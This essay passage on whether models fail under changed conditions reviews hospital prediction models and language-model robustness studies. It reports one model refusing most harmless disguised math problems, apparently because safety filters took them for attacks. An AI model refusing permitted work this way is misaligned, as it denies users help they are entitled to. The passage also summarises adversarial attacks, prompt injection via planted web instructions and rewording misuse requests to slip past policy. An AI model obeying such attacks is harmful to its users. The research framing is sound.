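Google Flu Trends is a well-known example from outside hospitals. From 2008, it estimated current flu levels in the United States from the frequency of certain searches, using a model fitted to past figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In the winter of 2012–13 its estimates reached about twice the CDC's figures, and a simple projection from CDC figures a few weeks old would have been more accurate. Critics blamed later changes to the search engine. They also blamed over-fitting, because Google had picked the search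 terms from about 50 million candidates. The over-fitting is close to optimized fragility, but the search engine changes could have made a less closely fitted model inaccurate too.

The COVID-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients in hospitals within weeks. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts from the first Epic model between November 2019 and April 2020. They compared the counts for the three weeks before and the three weeks after each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

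| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the 24 hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker, so even a perfect model would have issued alerts for a larger share of them. The increase therefore does not show that the model became less accurate. But the extra alerts burdened staff, and hospitals had designed their response to sepsis mainly for bacterial infections.

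### Which losses come from tuning

These accuracy losses have several causes, which often occur together. In the study by Zech and colleagues, most Mount Sinai X-rays came from inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images also counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. A drop in accuracy between hospitals can therefore come from differences in patients, labels or scanners, or from a shortcut the model learned. Only the experiment that controlled pneumonia rates isolates the effect of the shortcut.

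| Cause | Example | Does closer tuning cause the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut features | Hospital markers on X-rays | Yes, if a better fit relies more on the clue |
| Changed patient mix | Sicker patients in spring 2020 | Usually not |
| Changed label definitions | Several definitions of sepsis | No |
| Changed equipment | New scanners | Only if the model relied on details of the old ones |
| Workflow | No blood count in the first hour | No |
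| Inflated original figures | Credit for alerts after treatment began | No |

Patient mix can change a model's usefulness even when the model separates sick patients from healthy ones equally well. Suppose an alert catches 60 per cent of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10 per cent of other patients. If 7.1 per cent of patients have sepsis, as at Oregon Health & Science University, about 31 per cent of flagged patients have it. If 2.2 per cent do, as at MetroHealth, only about 12 per cent of flagged patients have it. Any model with these error rates would show the same fall, however complex it was.

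Inflated accuracy figures are the easiest problem to mistake for fragility, because they make an ordinary result at a new site look like a collapse. A buyer who knows only the developer's figure cannot tell whether the figure was inflated or the model is fragile. Yang, Zhang and colleagues state that the US Food and Drug Administration does not require external validation of clinical AI models and relies on the developer's own assessment.

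### Whether simpler models lose less

If close tuning causes the losses, simpler or less closely fitted models should do better at a new site, even if they do worse at the original one. Few of these studies tested this directly. DeGrave and colleagues did so for COVID-19, using AlexNet (a much older and simpler network) and a logistic regression on 1,024 fixed features from a network trained on ordinary photographs. The performance of both dropped at least as much as that of the main network. If a simpler model is less accurate at the original site and loses at least as much accuracy, it is also less accurate at the new one.

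Simplicity bias makes reliance on shortcuts less surprising, since a shortcut may be the simplest pattern in the data. A simple model can learn to detect a bright marker in the corner of an X-ray more easily than subtle changes in the lungs. If its capacity is limited, it may learn only the marker.

Results from the two Epic models also give little support to the idea that simpler models are safer. The first version was a simple logistic regression, yet its AUC in outside tests ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation*. Wong, Currey and colleagues ran both versions at the same four health systems, where the first version had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84. The second version, which used boosted trees, did better at every site and every alert threshold. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of complexity, because Epic had also changed how it developed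 the model, and each system had adjusted the new version to its own patients.

*Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) makes a similar comparison between departments of one hospital. In the emergency department, 95.1 per cent of the clinical variables were related to sepsis, compared with 37.7 per cent in intensive care. Fixed-rule scores became less accurate in departments where their variables were less informative, while machine-learning models were more stable. But the developers had trained the machine-learning models on patients from the whole hospital, so the training data already included these departments, unlike a new hospital.

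A simple projection predicted flu levels better than Google Flu Trends, a model chosen from millions of candidates. Part of the projection's advantage came from its use of more recent data from the CDC.

The number of parameters may be the wrong measure of tuning. Zech and colleagues used the same network on all five sets of patients, and it did best in Indiana when the hospital was not a useful clue in the training data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues also kept the architecture the same, and the networks that were fairest at new sites were those that retained the least information about patients' groups. Reliance on local clues mattered in both studies even though network size did not change, and making a model smaller does not necessarily reduce that reliance.

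## Whether more capable language models are more robust

In the hospital studies, simpler models did not hold up better at new sites than complex ones. Language models allow the same comparison over a much wider range of ability, from small models that struggle with school arithmetic to large ones that solve competition problems. The models with the best scores on standard tests should lose their lead when conditions change if training produces optimized fragility, and keep it if capability brings robustness.

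Whether more capable language models are more robust may depend on how the input changes. A user may reword a question by chance, whereas an attacker searches for words that make the model misbehave. Training a model to resist attackers can also make it refuse harmless requests, much as adversarial training lowers the standard accuracy of image classifiers.

### School arithmetic with new details

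In *GSM-Symbolic*, the best-known test of altered questions, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school arithmetic problems, into templates. A program filled in new names and numbers to make 50 versions of each question. In other sets, the researchers added conditions that changed the calculation, or a remark that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one example, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of them are smaller than average. Two of the models subtracted those five, although their size does not change the count.

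The table shows five of the 25 models. OpenAI's o1-preview was an early reasoning model, meaning it wrote a long chain of intermediate steps before answering.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 72.4% | 54.1% |
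| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models matched patterns from training problems, which contained only the information needed to solve them. Using every number would then be a shortcut that fails when a question includes a number that doesn't matter. Eight worked examples of the same question, without the irrelevant remark, did not help most of the models they examined.

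More accurate models sometimes lost more accuracy when the questions included an irrelevant remark. Gemma2-9B-it fell by 65 points, while the older Mistral-7B fell by 32, from 48.0 to 16.2 per cent. But Gemma2-9B-it was still the more accurate of the two with the remark, and o1-preview had the best score both with and without it. Among the top-scoring models, however, scores on the original questions were a poor predictor of scores with the remark. Gemma2-27B scored 92 per cent on the original questions and only 30 per cent with the remark, whereas o1-mini scored 93 and 66.

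The smaller drops from new names and numbers are less certain. A score of 85 per cent on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so a fall of 4 points could be due to chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that these drops would not be significant under a statistical test proposed by their critics. They also found that 21 of the 25 models scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions, perhaps because the originals had leaked into the training data.

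### What newer models lose

Rewording now reduces the strongest models' accuracy very little. In *MathRobust-LV*, Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025) used language models to rewrite each of 130 high-school problems four times. The rewrites changed the story, the wording and the letters for unknowns, but not the numbers or the answer. The researchers checked the new versions by hand and tested 34 models.

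| Model | Original problems | Reworded problems |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | 75.4% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus | 75.4% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5 | 97.7% | 96.9% |

GPT-5 lost the equivalent of one problem in 130. The small model lost more than 11 points, though its original score was the same as Claude Opus's.

These results also allow a rough check on the effect of tuning itself. The developers of DeepScaleR-1.5B made it by training another model in the study, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, further on mathematics with reinforcement learning. The extra training raised accuracy on the original problems only from 58.4 to 59.1 per cent, but on the reworded ones from 48.9 to 55.8. Over-tuning should have widened the gap between the two scores. Polaris-1.7B, which its developers made from Qwen3-1.7B in a similar way, gained 0.8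 points on the original problems and lost 1.0 on the reworded ones, but differences that small could easily be chance.

Small models have improved on the 2024 templates too. Kirtane and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, which scored 91.5 per cent with new names and numbers and 87.9 per cent with two extra conditions. Llama3-8B-instruct, a 2024 model of about the same size, had scored 74.6 and 28.3 per cent. The two studies used different prompts, and newer models may have seen the questions in training because Mirzadeh and colleagues had published them.

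*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) also applied several kinds of change to the same 100 seed questions. The stronger models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly handled new formats and paraphrases. Only GPT-4o-mini's performance collapsed when the questions included distracting material. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) ran a related test, in which the prompt included part of a solution with steps missing or unnecessary steps added. The accuracy of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash stayed between 98 and 100 per cent.

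### Unusual text, typing errors and Bengali

Some changes still cause large losses in accuracy. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) disguised problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. They used 13 reversible changes to the text, such as reversing the order of the words or writing them in a zigzag on a grid. Where a disguise needed decoding, the prompt explained the rule.

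Disguising the problems lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 3 per cent on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8 per cent. Among open-weight models, Nemotron-7B lost 53 per cent and Qwen3-30B lost 47 per cent, though both had done well on the undisguised problems. Qwen3-30B and one other open-weight model scored zero on some disguises that broke words into single characters. Golikov and colleagues conclude that the reasoning of open-weight models is "overfit to standard textual formatting", a description close to optimized fragility.

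The results have other possible explanations. A model that cannot decode the text fails even if it reasons well, and answers longer than 32,000 tokens (pieces of words) counted as wrong. The best models may also have had an advantage, because decoding the text gives them the exact wording of a published problem, whose answer they may have seen in training.

GPT-5.4 did worse with typing errors. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), its reasoning mode lost 14.7 points on average when researchers simulated keyboard slips, the largest loss among the frontier systems they tested. Its accuracy on clean text was almost the same as in the standard mode, 90.8 per cent. The researchers conclude that reasoning amplifies this kind of fragility, though their samples contained only 100 questions. GPT-5.4 probably handled the disguised AIME problems better because a reversible disguise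 preserves all the information and comes with a rule, whereas a typing error may destroy information and comes without warning.

Irrelevant details also reduce accuracy on Bengali problems. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 each lost about 20 per cent in accuracy when a problem contained two irrelevant details. Gemini 2.5 Flash had not collapsed under distraction in the English test. *DAGGER* (2026) reports losses on Bengali problems of 14.2 to 19.9 points for reasoning models and up to 40.7 points for standard models given worked examples. This fits the prediction that failures are more common where training data are sparse, since far less Bengali than English text is available for training. But that prediction is a weak test of the theory, and the English and Bengali problems differed.

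Leaked test questions make all of these drops harder to interpret. If a model had memorized a benchmark, rewording should turn right answers into wrong ones and rarely do the reverse. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports many cases in which a model failed on the original wording and succeeded on a paraphrase. Some apparent memorization is therefore sensitivity to wording, which can raise a score as well as lower it.

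### Model size and resistance to attack

A change chosen to cause an error is a harder test than a paraphrase. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied how resistance to such changes varies with model size. They trained models from two families to classify text, for instance as spam or not, and then used an automated attack to add a short string to each input. The attack success rate was the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack turned into errors.

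Size alone did not reliably make models more robust. On film reviews, the success rate of attacks fell from almost 100 per cent against the smallest Pythia model, with 7.6 million parameters, to under 20 per cent against the largest, with about 12 billion. On spam, attacks succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Size helped most clearly in models that had received safety training and had to refuse harmful requests.

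Howe and colleagues then used adversarial training. Within five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks fell from above 90 per cent to below 20, and further rounds took it below 5 per cent for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation.

An attacker can also use more computation. The researchers held the attack success rate at 2 per cent and measured how much computation the attacker needed as the defender did more adversarial training. For every model size, when the defender's computation doubled, the attacker's had to rise by less than a factor of two. If it had to rise by a factor of 1.5 each time, then after ten doublings the defender would be using 1,024 times as much computation and the attacker only about 58 times as much. Larger models gave the defender a better starting position, so defence might need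 less computation than attack at sizes beyond those tested, but this is an extrapolation from models that were small even in 2024.

The protection was also limited, as it is in image classifiers hardened against one set of perturbations. The models had learned to resist strings at the end of the text. Larger models kept most of this resistance when the string came slightly earlier, but no model reliably resisted strings at the beginning. Incomplete protection alone is not evidence that fragility is conserved.

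### Longer reasoning

A language model can use more computation when it answers, not just during training. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) varied how long o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned before answering. They did no adversarial training for the tasks. In one task, the model had to do arithmetic while ignoring a hostile message. In another, it answered questions using a web page where an attacker had planted instructions, an attack called prompt injection.

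In many of these settings, the attack success rate approached zero as reasoning grew longer. Sometimes the rate rose first, perhaps because a model needs a certain amount of computation to do what the attacker wants. Zaremba and colleagues stress that longer reasoning also improves performance on ordinary tasks, unlike many methods for making models robust.

This supports the view that capability brings robustness, and it suggests a limit to the comparison with highly optimized tolerance. A forester has to place firebreaks before a spark lands, but a reasoning model uses some of its computing resources after receiving the input, so it can direct them at the hazard it faces.

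Longer reasoning helps a model apply a rule but does not settle what the rule should be, and it helped much less consistently when the rules were vague. On requests for help with misuse, attackers often found a way to word the request so that answering it did not clearly break the policy, and longer reasoning did not reliably stop them. Even human judges disagreed about some of these answers.

The effect of longer reasoning depends on whether attackers can see the intermediate steps. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu and Xiang (2025) found that longer reasoning also made smaller open-weight reasoning models more robust when those steps were hidden, but consistently made them less robust when attackers could read the steps. This could happen because longer reasoning gives a model more chances to reveal something the attacker wants. If each step had, hypothetically,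 a 1 per cent chance of revealing it, ten steps would do so about 10 per cent of the time and 100 steps about 63 per cent. Wu and Xiang add that hiding the steps may not be enough if the model uses tools while reasoning or if an attacker can extract the steps.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) hypothesizes that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the training data, so models that are already robust gain the most. The paper reports that less robust models also benefit when attacks are weaker and so stay closer to ordinary inputs. If the hypothesis is right, longer reasoning extends the protection a model got from training but does not replace it.

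Developers publish success rates for prompt injection in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. These rates mean little without the test conditions. If attempts are independent, an attacker who succeeds on only 1 per cent of them will probably succeed within 100 attempts, and one who learns from each failure may do better. A developer that tests its own model also chooses the attacks, the settings and the definition of success, so two companies' figures are comparable only if all of these match.

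### The cost of hardening

Adversarial training usually maintained or improved the accuracy of Howe and colleagues' models on unaltered validation data, whereas image classifiers trained this way typically lose accuracy. One likely reason is that the attack on text added a string and left the original words alone, so a model could learn to ignore the string without giving up any useful evidence. An attack on a photograph can alter every pixel, including the faint patterns that help to identify the object. The result may not extend to attackers who can rewrite the whole text. It also concerns classifiers, so it does not show whether adversarial training would make a chatbot less helpful.

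On the disguised AIME problems, Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52 per cent on average, about as much as that of the weakest open-weight models. Golikov and colleagues found that the drop came from refusals rather than bad reasoning, as the model refused most prompts that involved manipulating symbols. They suspect that its safety filters mistook the disguised problems for attacks, but they did not test this explanation. If they are right, hardening the model against attacks caused a large measured loss of accuracy, though on a very unusual kind of request.

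This loss of helpfulness would resemble the tradeoff in Tsipras and colleagues' distribution, where a harmless input and an attacked one can look the same but need opposite answers. A filter that reacts only to scrambled text has to treat a scrambled mathematics problem and a scrambled attack alike, but a system that decodes the text first can tell them apart. Unlike the theoretical tradeoff, this one could therefore shrink as models improve. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered most of the same problems, but the experiment did not measure how well any of the three models resisted real attacks, so it does not prove that a model can be both helpful and secure.

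Making models more robust through longer reasoning requires more computation but does not reduce accuracy. In *DAGGER*, the reasoning models used about 5.2 times as many tokens as the standard ones. A company that shortens the reasoning to save money may lose some of that robustness.

### Comparing versions of one model

For reworded questions, the evidence mostly suggests that more capable models are more robust. The strongest models lose the least accuracy, and the most accurate models generally stay ahead after the rewording. The failures with typing errors, unusual formats and Bengali distractors are more compatible with optimized fragility, but they could also be ordinary gaps in ability, because the models being compared differ in size, training data and safety filters.

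As with natural shifts, a developer could separate these explanations by saving copies of one model throughout its training on mathematics and checking whether accuracy on altered questions starts to fall while accuracy on ordinary ones is still rising. The questions should be written after the developer collected the training data, and every copy should have the same limit on answer length.

A test of hardening would compare the same model before and after safety training, at several sizes. Outside evaluators would need a fixed budget and freedom to adapt their attacks to each version, including attacks that the training did not cover. They should also send harmless requests that resemble attacks and count the refusals. If larger models became more secure without refusing more of these requests, the gain in robustness would come from their greater capability. If safety training increased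 these refusals, or the success of attacks it did not cover, at every size, that would be evidence that hardening moves fragility from some inputs to others.
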